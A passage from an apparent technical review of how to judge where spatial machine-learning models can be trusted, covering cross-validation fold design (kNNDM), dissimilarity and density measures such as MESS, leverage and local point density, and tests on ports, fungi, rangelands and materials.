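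The error outside the area of applicability rose from 0.38 to 0.44 between the two versions. A higher threshold could cause this, because it moves the excluded cells most similar to the training data inside and leaves the less similar ones outside. But the models must also have differed slightly, because the cross-validation errors in the clustered case changed, and the threshold doesn't affect those.

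In the clustered case, holding out whole clusters nearly doubled the stated error and made the area considerably larger. Meyer and Pebesma call the true error "comparable" to the stated one for both kinds of fold, though it was always higher, by 10% to 28%. Using the random-fold error for the wider area would have been much less accurate, understating the true error by more than half in the journal version (0.019 instead of 0.046). These figures come from one simulated outcome with one set of locations, so they give little idea of how far the stated error usually falls below the true one.

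### The dispute over random and spatial cross-validation

Both the stated error and the area depend on the folds, and environmental modellers disagree about how to form them. Linnenbrink and colleagues trace the disagreement to Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues (2020), who criticised random folds for ignoring spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to be alike. With random folds, a model that has only memorised local patterns can do well, because the test data contain the same patterns.

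The usual remedy is to keep test and training points far enough apart that their values are no longer correlated, for example by dividing the map into blocks and holding out one block at a time. The choice of evaluation method can change whether a model appears accurate. In Ploton and colleagues' study of forest biomass in central Africa, R² for the same kind of prediction ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the method.

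Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They recommended a probability sample, in which every place on the map has a known chance of selection. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its cells, and a random sample of cells can estimate that average without bias even if neighbouring cells are alike. Where no such sample exists, they considered random cross-validation a possible substitute and advised against spatial cross-validation altogether.

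Their main objection was that enforcing independence tests the model on a harder task than making the map. If plots are spread evenly over a region, most cells have a plot nearby. Holding out a large block then tests the model on places much further from the data than most cells are. In their simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated the error when the training points were placed at random or nearly so.

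The same simulation also supported their opponents' view, because random cross-validation considerably underestimated the error when the points were clustered. Some later studies still cited the paper to justify random folds. Whether that was reasonable depends on how their samples were distributed. Large ecological databases, which combine many separate surveys, are often strongly clustered.

The argument matters for the area of applicability because an unsuitable test can produce an area and an error estimate that are consistent with each other but of little use. Random folds with clustered data give a low error estimate that applies to only a small part of the map. If the data are evenly spread, block folds give a large area but overestimate the error for most of the map.

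### Nearest neighbour distance matching

In 2022, Milà and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour distance matching to resolve the dispute. They tried to make predicting the test points about as hard as predicting the map's cells, whether or not the test and training points were independent. They measured difficulty by the distance from each cell to its nearest training point, usually in kilometres.

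The procedure Meyer and colleagues describe first measures the distance from many map locations to the nearest training point. It then holds out one training point at a time and measures its distance to the nearest remaining one. If the held-out points are closer to the training data than the map locations are, it also removes some of their neighbours from training until the two sets of distances have similar distributions. It removes many neighbours when the training points are clustered but few when they are evenly spread, in which case the result resembles ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation.

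Because this method trains a new model for every held-out point, it is slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore developed kNNDM, a version with only a few folds. It sorts the training points into clusters, merges the clusters into the desired number of folds, and repeats this for different numbers of clusters. It then keeps the folds whose distribution of distances best matches that of the map. It measures the match with the Wasserstein statistic, which is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves.

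For two equally long lists of distances, the statistic is the average gap between values at the same position after sorting both lists. Suppose three map cells are 10, 100 and 400 km from the nearest plot. If random folds give distances of 5, 10 and 15 km, the gaps are 5, 90 and 385 km, which average 160 km. If regional folds give 20, 120 and 300 km, the gaps are 10, 20 and 100 km, which average about 43 km, so the method would choose the regional folds.

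The folds can differ greatly in size, and CAST's default settings allow a single fold to contain up to half of the training points. The manual therefore advises pooling all held-out predictions and calculating one RMSE from them, rather than averaging the scores of the folds.

For the South American plant map with all 11 predictors, Meyer and colleagues obtained an RMSE of 24 species and an R² of 0.71 from random folds, but 33 species and 0.47 from kNNDM. The choice of folds also affected which model looked best. With kNNDM, a version with only five predictors had an RMSE of 32, slightly better than the full model, while random folds showed practically no difference between the two. Some of that improvement may be illusory, because the researchers used the kNNDM error to select the five predictors. They also had no independent sample of the continent, so they could not check whether 33 is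 closer to the truth than 24. The argument for the kNNDM estimate relies on simulations and on the fact that most of South America is far from any plot.

Cross-validation with distance matching may overestimate the error inside the area of applicability. Distance matching is meant to estimate the average error of the whole map, but the threshold then removes the least familiar cells, which often have the largest errors. Results from Schumacher and colleagues fit this explanation. They simulated 100 sampling points in Europe, either random or in ten clusters, and used kNNDM for both. For the clustered points, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.11, the same as the true error of the whole map, but the true error inside the area was only 0.078. For the random points, the cross-validation RMSE was 0.05, close to the true error of 0.044 inside the area, while the error of the whole map was 0.10.

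By default, kNNDM matches geographic distances, while the threshold comes from weighted distances in predictor space. If nearby places tend to have similar climates, folds matched by geographic distance will roughly match in predictor space too. In mountains, where conditions change over short distances, they may not. CAST can also match the folds in predictor space, which would be closer to the purpose of the threshold.

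### The 2026 simulation

In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the Amazon simulation that Wadoux and colleagues had used to argue against spatial cross-validation. Two of the three researchers had helped develop kNNDM, and one is Hanna Meyer, so it helps that the basic set-up came from critics of spatial cross-validation. They used a random forest to predict forest biomass from 28 predictors, including climate and satellite data.

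They compared four ways of placing the training points: at random, with some areas left out, in clusters, and all in one region while the model had to predict another. For each, they estimated the RMSE with random folds, spatial blocks, kNNDM and an independent random sample of the whole prediction area. They repeated this 100 times and compared each estimate with the true RMSE.

Random folds worked well for random points but were too optimistic when the sampling left gaps. Spatial blocks were generally too pessimistic unless the points were strongly clustered or the model had to predict a new region. kNNDM gave reliable estimates for the first three sampling designs. This supports the view that Wadoux and their opponents were each right about a different kind of dataset. Linnenbrink and colleagues place these datasets on a continuum, from maps with training data everywhere to maps of places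 with none, and most real maps fall in between.

They still agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample can give an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy. They recommend kNNDM for the common case where nobody has collected such a sample. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment* (2026), Brenning and Suesse instead propose reweighting the test errors to match the map.

All three kinds of cross-validation underestimated the model's error when it predicted a new region. Spatial blocks and kNNDM matched the distances on the map more closely than random folds did, but neither could test the model on conditions missing from the training region.

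The threshold can help here because it comes from the same limited test. Cells with conditions unlike any in the training region have higher DIs than those that occurred in cross-validation, so they fall outside the area. The estimates matched the true error more closely when Linnenbrink and colleagues compared the two only inside the area. Random folds gave a much smaller area than the other two methods, as in Meyer and Pebesma's clustered case, so a low error estimate from random folds applied to only a limited part of the map. None of the three methods gave a valid error estimate for the excluded cells, and getting one would require field data from the new region.

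## Other measures of coverage, and the error they predict

The dissimilarity index compares a new input with its single nearest training point. Older methods draw one boundary around all the training data. They are simple and still common, but most miss gaps inside it. Newer methods also count how many training points lie nearby.

### A ring of plots with an empty middle

Suppose botanists have surveyed 24 plots whose climates form an evenly spaced ring on a graph of rainfall against temperature. Temperature ranges from 10 to 30 °C and rainfall from 500 to 2,500 mm. No plot is near the centre of the ring, at 20 °C and 1,500 mm.

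One new site, the centre site, has exactly 20 °C and 1,500 mm. Another, the corner site, has 29.5 °C and 2,450 mm, which puts it outside the ring at the top right. Some plots are that hot and some are that wet, but no plot is both.

### Ranges and the MESS map

The simplest boundary accepts any input whose value for each predictor lies between that predictor's minimum and maximum in the training data. With two predictors this is a rectangle, and chemists call the general version a bounding box. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (2012) notes that a box cannot reveal empty regions inside it and ignores correlations between predictors. The box around the ring contains both new sites.

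Ecologists use a graded version, the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS). *The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) introduced it for models that predict where a species can live from the conditions at sites where it has been recorded. The paper's example was the cane toad, which has been spreading across Australia since its introduction in 1935. The models had to predict where the toad could live in areas it had not yet reached and under future climates.

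MESS scores the new site on each predictor. *Digital soil mapping including additional point sampling* gives the formula, in which f is the percentage of training points with a lower value of that predictor than the new site.

| Position of the new value | Score for that predictor |
|---|---|
| at or below the training minimum (f = 0) | 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) |
| in the lower half of the training values | 2f |
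| in the upper half of the training values | 2 × (100 − f) |
| above the training maximum (f = 100) | 100 × (maximum − value) / (maximum − minimum) |

A site's MESS value is the lowest of these scores. A site with 34 °C and 1,500 mm of rain would score 100 × (30 − 34) / 20 = −20 for temperature, so its MESS value would be −20 even though its rainfall is ordinary.

The centre site scores 92, close to the maximum of 100. Eleven of the 24 plots are cooler than 20 °C, so f is about 46 for temperature, and it is the same for rainfall. The warmest training plot, at 30 °C and 1,500 mm, scores only 8 because 23 of the 24 plots are cooler. The score depends on how close each value is to that predictor's median, so a site in a gap in the training data can score higher than a training plot.

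Most users look only at the sign of the value. *Assessing the Potential Distribution of Eriocheir sinensis Under Climate Change* (2026), a study of the Chinese mitten crab, takes a negative value to mean that at least one predictor is outside its training range. In *Modeling the potential range expansion of larger grain borer, Prostephanus truncatus*, Arthur, Morrison and Morey (2019) removed every cell with a negative value from their world maps of the beetle, which eats stored maize.

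This rule treats all predictors alike. One of the beetle models used six climate variables, two of which had no permutation importance. The rule could still remove a cell from the map because one of those two was slightly out of range. A predictor with zero importance has no effect on the DI.

MESS has a practical advantage because a second map can show which predictor has the lowest score in each cell, and so whether heat or rainfall, for example, is the unfamiliar condition. In the toad study, every prediction involved some extrapolation, even for today's climate. The models mostly agreed about the present but disagreed widely about a much warmer future. Cross-validation scores were little help in choosing between them. Across 24 combinations of model and data, the scores had correlations of only −0.2 to 0.3 with three measures of how the future predictions compared with those of a separate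 model based on toad physiology.

Elith and colleagues warned that MESS does not detect changes in the correlations between predictors. For example, the corner site has a MESS value of 25, well above zero, even though no plot is both that hot and that rainy.

### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the training points. With two predictors, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. For the ring of plots, the hull is almost a circle, so it excludes the corner site. But it includes the centre site, where there are no training plots, because a convex shape cannot have a hole. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection, also using points on a circle.

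A hull is also sensitive to outliers. If the botanists added one plot at 40 °C and 1,500 mm, the hull would stretch to include it and a wedge of climates with no other plots. A modeller could leave out extreme points before drawing the hull, but would then have to decide which points are extreme.

### Distance from the mean

Another approach measures how far a new input is from the mean of the training data. CAST's Mahalanobis option compares pairs of points, but the same formula can compare an input x with the training mean m:

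D = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

S is again the covariance matrix, so the measure accounts for correlated predictors. With two predictors, the points at a given distance D form an ellipse around the mean. The measure still doesn't solve the problem of the hole, because the mean can lie in the middle of an empty region.

Chemists often use leverage, a closely related measure from linear regression. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* (2026) applies it to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The formula is

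h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

where X is the table of training data, with one row per compound. If X and x include a 1 for the regression's intercept, h equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), so leverage puts inputs in the same order as D. The usual cut-off is 3(p + 1)/n for p predictors and n training points, which is three times the average leverage of the training points.

For the ring, the cut-off is 3 × 3 / 24 = 0.375. The centre site has a leverage of 0.04, the lowest possible value, so the emptiest part of the data counts as the most familiar. Each training plot has a leverage of 0.125. The corner site has 0.19, so it is also inside. The boundary is a circle with twice the radius of the ring, so a site at 39 °C would be inside it, although the warmest plot is at only 30 °C. The PFAS study combines leverage with a bounding box, which would exclude the 39 °C site but not the centre or corner site.

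*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) combined ranges and Mahalanobis distance for species maps. The open-source mapping foundation OSGeo hosts a version of the paper's tool, ExDet. It labels values outside the training range as type 1 novelty and new combinations of values within that range as type 2. For type 2, it divides a site's Mahalanobis distance from the training mean by the largest such distance in the training data, and a ratio above 1 counts as new. The corner site gets 1.34 and the centre site gets 0.

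The table compares these measures with the DI, which here gives both predictors equal weight and treats each plot as its own fold.

| Measure | Cut-off | Centre site | Corner site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | range of each predictor | inside | inside |
| MESS | 0 | 92, inside | 25, inside |
| Convex hull | edge of the hull | inside | outside |
| Leverage | 0.375 | 0.04, inside | 0.19, inside |
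| ExDet, type 2 | 1 | 0, inside | 1.34, outside |
| DI | 0.20 | 0.75, outside | 0.26, outside |

Only the DI excludes the centre site, because only the DI depends on the distance to the nearest plot. The ring is an extreme case, and distance from the mean would be a reasonable guide if the data were densest in the middle. But field samples often form separate clusters, such as lowland and highland plots, and the mean can easily fall in the gap between them.

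### Counting the neighbours

The DI depends only on the nearest training plot, so a site with ten plots at a distance of 0.3 has the same DI as a site with one plot at that distance. Schumacher and colleagues expect better predictions for the site with ten, because a single plot may be unusual or badly measured and the model has no other nearby data to correct for it. In their classification example, the training point nearest to the new input belongs to one class but most of the other points around it belong to another, so a classifier that follows the nearest point picks the wrong class.

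The local point density (LPD) is the number of training points within the threshold distance of a new input. It is 0 outside the area of applicability and at least 1 inside. The LPD distinguishes well-covered from thinly covered places inside the area without changing its boundary.

The count depends on the cross-validation folds because the threshold depends on them. In the earlier example with plots A, B and C, the threshold is 0.84 if each plot is its own fold, which corresponds to a weighted distance of 3.61. Site Q is 2.00 from B, 4.24 from A and 5.00 from C, so its LPD is 1. If A and B share a fold, the threshold rises to 1.42, or a distance of 6.08, and Q's LPD rises to 3 even though the training data are unchanged.

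The LPD also rises with the size of the training set, so 20 neighbours is a high count for a model trained on 100 points but a very low one for a model trained on 10,000. A plot just inside the threshold counts as much as one with exactly the same climate as the new site, so two sites with an LPD of 5 may have very different DIs.

Calculating the LPD takes longer than calculating the DI alone because the software has to check every training point instead of stopping at the nearest. CAST calculates the LPD only on request. According to the manual by Meyer and colleagues, the package can also list the training points behind each cell's count, so a user can look up the plots that support a prediction.

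### From coverage to an expected error

Cross-validation can relate the DI and the LPD, which do not themselves measure error, to the likely size of the error, because it gives every training point a prediction error as well as a DI and an LPD. Meyer and Pebesma used it this way for the DI, and Schumacher and colleagues did the same for the LPD.

The software sorts the training points by DI and calculates the RMSE of the five with the lowest values. It then drops the lowest point, adds the next one and recalculates the RMSE, repeating this until it reaches the last point. Suppose seven held-out plots, in order of increasing DI, have errors of 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5 species. The RMSE is √(34/5) ≈ 2.6 for plots 1 to 5, √(66/5) ≈ 3.6 for plots 2 to 6 and √(90/5) ≈ 4.2 for plots 3 to 7.

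With only five errors in each window, and four of them shared with the next, these values are noisy. CAST fits a smooth curve to them and uses it to estimate an RMSE for every cell on the map. By default the curve is monotone, so the expected error cannot fall as the DI increases or rise as the LPD increases. This prevents the curve from following chance reversals, but it also means that a rising curve is not in itself evidence that errors grow with the DI, because the method does not allow a falling one.

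The curve is only reliable for DIs that occurred in cross-validation. To cover a wider range, CAST can repeat the cross-validation with folds made of similar training points, starting with three large groups and ending with single points. This usually raises the threshold too, and it requires training the model many more times.

A user who can accept an RMSE of at most 4 species can also use the curve to find the corresponding DI or LPD, then hide all cells with a higher DI or a lower LPD.

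### Distance against density in a simulation

Schumacher and colleagues tested both curves on their simulated map of Europe, with random and with clustered sampling points. They fitted the curves using only cross-validation results, as a modeller without the true map would have to. They compared the predicted RMSE with the true RMSE of map cells that had similar DIs or LPDs. The last column of the table gives the typical difference between these two RMSEs, in the units of the outcome.

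| Sampling | Measure | R² between predicted and true RMSE | Typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DI | 0.57 | 0.013 |
| Random | LPD | 0.74 | 0.011 |
| Clustered | DI | 0.40 | 0.030 |
| Clustered | LPD | 0.71 | 0.020 |

The LPD did better with both kinds of sample. It reduced the typical difference by a third for clustered points but hardly changed it for random points, where the R² values exaggerate its advantage. All of these figures describe averages over groups of cells, so neither measure predicts the error of a single cell nearly this well.

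With clustered points, the DI curve underestimated the error for cells with higher DIs. In both simulations, the DI curve tended to be furthest from the true error where the LPD was low, so the LPD adds information that the nearest distance lacks. However, the LPD curve greatly overestimated the error in some areas of the clustered map.

Errors also varied widely within the area of applicability, which a single average does not show. They were larger than the cross-validation RMSE in cells with few neighbours and much smaller in cells with many.

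However, comparing LPDs between the two samples would be misleading. With clustered points, the average cell had 31 neighbours and the area of applicability covered 96.1% of the map, compared with 18 neighbours and 90.1% with random points. Yet the true error inside the area was larger with clustered points. LPD and coverage were probably higher because the clustered folds were further apart, which raised the threshold and brought more points within it.

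Schumacher and colleagues expect the link between LPD and error to be weaker when the model lacks important predictors, as Meyer and Pebesma did for the DI. They also caution that many neighbours don't guarantee a good prediction where the outcome changes quickly, while a single neighbour may be enough where it changes slowly and the data contain little noise. They want tests with more complicated outcomes, and have not yet tested a curve that combines the DI and the LPD, which seems the obvious next step.

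### Plant species in the Amazon

The South American map of plant species shows what the count can add. The model uses 703 training plots and five predictors, and the average cell has 50 similar plots. In Patagonia, parts of the Andes and short stretches of the west coast, the DI is high and the LPD is low, so both measures indicate poor coverage.

The DI and the LPD give different pictures of the western Amazon. Cells there have low DIs, because each resembles at least one plot, but they also have low LPDs, because few other plots are similar. The LPD curve predicts larger errors in the rainforest than the DI curve does, which would make the region a good place for new plots. A botanist using only the DI would see little reason to do more surveys there.

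Schumacher and colleagues had no independent plots to check this prediction against. The model's cross-validation R² was only 0.53, so much of its error may come from influences on species numbers that climate and elevation do not capture. More plots in the Amazon would not necessarily reduce that part of the error.

### Kernel density

Schultz and colleagues, who work on models that predict the properties of materials, measure density with kernel density estimation. This method places a small hill, the kernel, on each training point in predictor space and adds up the heights of the hills, so the density is high where many hills overlap.

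The LPD is a simple version of this in which every training point within the threshold adds 1 and every point beyond it adds nothing. Schultz and colleagues use the Epanechnikov kernel, which gives closer points more weight. A training point at distance r adds an amount proportional to 1 − (r/b)², where b is the bandwidth, and adds nothing if r is larger than b. With a bandwidth of 2, this expression equals 0.75 at distance 1 and about 0.10 at distance 1.9.

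They then convert the density into a dissimilarity:

d = 1 − (density at the new input) / (highest density at any training point)

If those two points are the only ones within the bandwidth, the density at the new input is about 0.85. If the densest training point has a density of 8.5 on the same scale, d is 0.90. A d of 0 means the input is in the most crowded part of the data, and a d of 1 means no training point is within the bandwidth. The centre of the ring has a d of 1 if the bandwidth is smaller than the ring's radius.

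The method standardises the predictors and estimates a single bandwidth for all of them from the distances between neighbouring training points. It does not weight predictors by importance, so the modeller has to remove irrelevant ones beforehand.

Schumacher and colleagues rejected kernel density for their own purpose because computing time and memory grow rapidly with the number of predictors. This is a serious problem when the density is needed throughout predictor space, but a modeller needs it only at the training points and the new inputs. In tests by Schultz and colleagues, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of predictors, up to about 1,000. The score for telling reliable from unreliable predictions was about 0.09 lower with larger sets of predictors than with 25 or 50, and Schultz and colleagues suggest using no more than about 50.

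### A cut-off based on errors

The threshold for the area of applicability depends on the distances in cross-validation, not the errors. Schultz and colleagues choose their cut-off from the errors, so they need some predictions that are likely to be bad. Besides ordinary cross-validation, they sort the data into two or three clusters and hold out a whole cluster at a time, resampling repeatedly to get more cases.

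They label a held-out prediction as out of domain if its error is at least as large as the average error from always guessing the mean outcome. They then choose the cut-off for d with the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are in domain, and recall is the share of in-domain predictions that the cut-off accepts.

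The tests used four types of model on five datasets: diffusion in metals, the strength of steels, radiation damage in steels, superconductors and an artificial problem. F1 was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a cut-off that rejects nothing can also have a high F1. For random forests on the superconductor data, 62% of the held-out predictions were in domain. Accepting all of them gives a precision of 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.77, which are exactly the scores in the paper. The figures show this pattern in seven of the 20 combinations. Schultz and colleagues advise changing the cut-off when this happens, for example by requiring a minimum precision. In the other 13 combinations, the best cut-off was 0.99 or higher, so almost all the inputs the method rejected had practically no training data within the bandwidth.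 The method then works much like a limit on the distance to the nearest training point.

The method did better on groups of predictions. Schultz and colleagues sorted the held-out predictions by d into ten groups and labelled a group as out of domain if its RMSE was at least the standard deviation of the outcome. In 16 of the 20 combinations, a cut-off on d perfectly separated the out-of-domain groups from the rest. Averaging helps because a single prediction can be accurate or inaccurate by chance. But ten groups are few, and they chose and scored each cut-off on the same groups, which they acknowledge can lead to overfitting. The finding that RMSE generally rose with d is better supported.

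They also compared d with chemical knowledge, which can be done without knowing the prediction errors. For the model of steel strength, d separated the original steels almost perfectly from copper alloys, aluminium alloys and unusual iron alloys. It did less well for diffusion in metals, where a cut-off strict enough to ensure that 95% of the accepted materials came from suitable chemical families also rejected 80% of the materials from those families.

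A high d is better at identifying large errors than small differences in accuracy. On the artificial problem, the cut-off for a random forest had a precision of 0.93 when "in domain" meant more accurate than guessing the mean. When Schultz and colleagues required errors a hundred times smaller, precision fell to 0.19.

The cut-off also needs suitable training data. If the data do not form distinct clusters, holding out a cluster produces too few bad predictions to show where the cut-off should be. If the predictors contain no information about the outcome, as when Schultz and colleagues shuffled the outcomes, every group is out of domain, so there is no cut-off to find.

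### Searching for new materials

A user can set a higher standard than guessing the mean. Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did so in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, a search for materials with an unusually low or high work function, the energy needed to remove an electron from a surface. Jacobs had helped develop the kernel density method. The team trained a random forest on 58,332 surfaces with computed work functions, then applied it to about 11 million surfaces of metallic compounds from two databases.

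They set the cut-off at d = 0.97, where the RMSE of held-out groups reached about half the standard deviation of the outcome. That is an R² of roughly 0.75 (guessing the mean gives 0). About 95% of the 11 million surfaces passed. The team narrowed these down using the model's predictions and simulations of how the surface atoms shift, then ran quantum-mechanical calculations on about 1,500 candidates. The calculations gave 209 surfaces with work functions below 2 electronvolts (eV) and 227 above 6 eV.

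Meng and colleagues report that the cut-off classified 95.4% of held-out cases correctly, although the two shares they give for correct classifications, 84% and 9.4%, add up to 93.4%. It wrongly accepted 0.64%. The team did not run the final calculations on any rejected surfaces, so the search does not show how much the cut-off helped.

The measure d also doesn't match the aim of the search, because a low d means that a surface's predictors are familiar, while the team wanted surfaces with extreme outcomes. When they trained the model only on work functions between 2 and 10 eV and tested it on surfaces outside that range, the average error was 1.87 eV, compared with 0.12 eV for new materials in general. A random forest cannot predict a value below the lowest outcome in its training data, even for a surface with a d of 0.

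## Tests of dissimilarity against known errors

Most of the evidence that prediction error grows with distance from the training data comes from simulated maps. Simulations like Meyer and Pebesma's favour the method because they give the model every predictor that affects the outcome. A real outcome, such as the number of plant species at a site, also depends on unrecorded factors and is measured with error, both of which weaken the link between distance and prediction error. The simulation studies also come largely from people who developed the method.

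Tests on real outcomes also generally find that error increases with the DI, but the relation is often much weaker than the correlation of 0.71 in Meyer and Pebesma's main example.

### Ports

*Watching Trade from Space* tests the DI on 68 ports in the United States. The model uses boosted decision trees to predict the weight of cargo passing through each port from 11 satellite variables, such as brightness at night, and 90 recorded characteristics, such as berth depth. Customs records give the true weight, so the error can be calculated for each port left out of training.

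The paper measures the link by rank correlation. This means ranking the ports by DI, ranking them again by error, and comparing the two orders. The result is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a port's two ranks and n is the number of ports. Suppose five ports, in order of increasing DI, rank 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 by error. The differences are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, their squares add up to 14, and ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The port with the higher DI has the larger error in six of the ten possible pairs, compared with five by chance. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same score, but for the average distance to the five nearest training points.

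The real ports look much like this example. Across all 68, the rank correlation between DI and error was 0.295 (p = 0.015). Across 60 random half-splits of the ports, it averaged 0.25 and was positive in 56. That count is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all 60 splits draw on the same 68 ports. The correlation for the full set is also uncertain because there are so few ports, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.50 by the usual approximation.

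At the median port, the model is wrong by a factor of 2.9. The paper presents the DI as a way to give each port its own expected error instead of relying on one accuracy figure, but a correlation this weak offers only limited support for that use. The paper does not report the error for each quarter of the DI range, on the grounds that 17 ports are too few for a stable median.

Geographic remoteness did not reliably indicate a bad prediction either. When the test left out whole regions, the average error was equivalent to a factor of 1.3 for the two Alaskan ports and a factor of 8 for the 18 ports on the Gulf Coast. Most people looking at a map would probably expect the Alaskan ports to have the larger error, though two ports are weak evidence.

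### Soil fungi

Young, Van Nuland and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features*. They predicted how many species of ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live in partnership with tree roots, were in each of about 12,000 soil samples from Europe and Asia. Their main predictors were numbers that a neural network called Tessera computes from a year of satellite images.

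The worst-predicted tenth of the samples accounted for 39.7% of the total absolute error. Young and colleagues then tested whether they could identify such samples without knowing the true number of species. They flagged a tenth of the samples by each of four criteria and calculated how much of the total error those samples contained. A criterion no better than chance would capture about 10% of the error, which corresponds to a score of 1.

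| Samples flagged | Error captured, as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted number of species | 1.94 |
| Fewest other samples within 1 km | 1.67 |
| Greatest average distance to several nearest training samples, in satellite features | 1.65 |
| Greatest distance to the nearest training sample | 1.60 |
| Largest actual errors, known only afterwards | 3.97 |

The model's average error was just under 30 species, so a score of 1.60 means an average error of roughly 46 species for the flagged samples and 27 for the rest. This difference is large enough to help decide where to dig next. But the flagged tenth contained only 16% of the total error, so at least three fifths of the error in the worst-predicted samples came from samples this criterion missed.

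High predictions were the best warning of large errors because errors tend to be larger where there are more species to count. The average error was 6.7 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predictions and 71.5 in the quarter with the highest. Absolute error is therefore a slightly unfair test of distance. Young and colleagues also measured error relative to the observed number of species, and by that measure the badly predicted samples were still more isolated and less like the training data than the others.

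A count of samples within 1 km did about as well as distance in satellite features, possibly because neighbouring samples often come from the same study and share its laboratory methods, for which the model has no predictor.

The worst-predicted tenth of samples had an average of 8 other samples within 1 km, while the rest had 87. With random folds, a sample with 87 neighbours nearly always has some of them in the training data, so much of the measured link may reflect the difference between samples with near-copies in the training data and samples without. That makes the test weaker evidence about forests hundreds of kilometres from any sample, which a map of fungi would also have to cover. When Young and colleagues kept the test samples roughly 2 km from the training samples, R² fell from about 0.54 to about 0.30.

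### Similar regions far apart

The ports and fungi studies measure how far single inputs are from the training data. Other researchers have compared whole regions, training a model in one and testing it in another.

In *Ecological Dissimilarity Matters More Than Geographical Distance When Predicting Land Surface Indicators* (2024), Zhou, Okin and colleagues used 28,196 field plots from the rangelands of the western United States. They chose 71 ecoregions, areas with broadly similar ecosystems, that had at least 100 plots each. For each ecoregion, they trained a random forest to predict an outcome such as the percentage of ground covered by plants, then tested it in each of the other 70. This gave 71 × 70 = 4,970 errors for each outcome.

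They compared these errors with the distance in kilometres between the regions' centres and with two measures of ecological dissimilarity. The first is the straight-line distance between the regions' averages on 20 standardised field measurements. The second needs no field data and compares the size and timing of the seasonal cycles in six variables, including soil moisture, surface temperature and greenness.

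Error increased with distance in kilometres overall, but little or not at all among the half of the pairs that were ecologically most alike. Among the less similar half, errors were larger and rose steeply with distance. Both ecological measures gave this pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that North American data could therefore be used to map bare ground in the grasslands of central Asia, although they tested the idea only within the western United States.

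The result is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. When Zhou and colleagues removed the closest regions from the training data step by step, the error rose in nearly the same way whether they measured closeness geographically or ecologically. The comparison also favours the field-based measure, which includes the kinds of measurement that the model predicts. Two regions with very different plant cover are dissimilar by definition, and that same difference makes a model trained in one likely to be wrong in the other. The satellite-based measure is closer to what a map-maker could use in an unsampled region, but Zhou and colleagues chose its six variables because they agreed best with the field-based measure.

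Neither measure weights predictors by their importance to the model, as the DI does. The study therefore supports the idea behind the DI, that similar conditions matter more than nearness, but does not test the DI itself.

Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, quantified a similar comparison for models that classify images and texts from different countries. They measured the distance between countries' data by applying optimal transport to the lists of numbers that neural networks compute from each image or text. Optimal transport finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least movement. In one dimension, the amount of movement is the Wasserstein statistic that kNNDM uses.

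They trained one model in each country and measured how much accuracy it lost elsewhere:

loss = (accuracy of the local model − accuracy of the imported model) / accuracy of the local model

If a model trained in Brazil classifies 75% of Brazilian photographs correctly and a model trained in France classifies 60% of them correctly, the loss is 15/75 = 20%. The table shows the rank correlation between distance and loss across pairs of countries.

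| Data | Image or text features | Location features (GeoCLIP) | Both combined | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr photographs | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Flickr captions | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Satellite images of land use | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Photographs of common objects | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Distances based on image features did better than distances in kilometres on all three image datasets. For captions, text features did slightly worse than kilometres. GeoCLIP, a neural network trained on photographs with known locations, turns coordinates into a list of numbers. It needs only coordinates from the new country, yet it did better than the image or text features on two of the four datasets. Its training photographs came from Flickr, which probably helped with the first two rows but doesn't explain the good result for satellite images.

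The comparison with a local model makes this a cleaner test than the one on ports. Even a port with familiar characteristics may have a large error because its trade is hard for any model to predict. Dividing by the local model's accuracy removes much of that difficulty, so the loss of accuracy mainly reflects the effect of training in another country. However, the pairs are not independent, because each country appears in many of them. In the last dataset, for example, the 342 possible ordered pairs come from only 19 countries.

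Zhang and colleagues also used the distances to choose training data. They fixed the total at 2,000 photographs, taken from one, two or five countries. At each step they added the country that brought the combined pool closest to the target country, which was not always the next closest country on its own. Choosing countries this way gave better accuracy for China, Brazil and the United States than choosing them at random. Even choosing by geographic distance was better than choosing at random.

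### Molecules

Chemists had tested the relation between dissimilarity and prediction error long before map-makers began using it. Sheridan and colleagues reported in 2004 that predictions tend to be more accurate for molecules similar to those in the training set.

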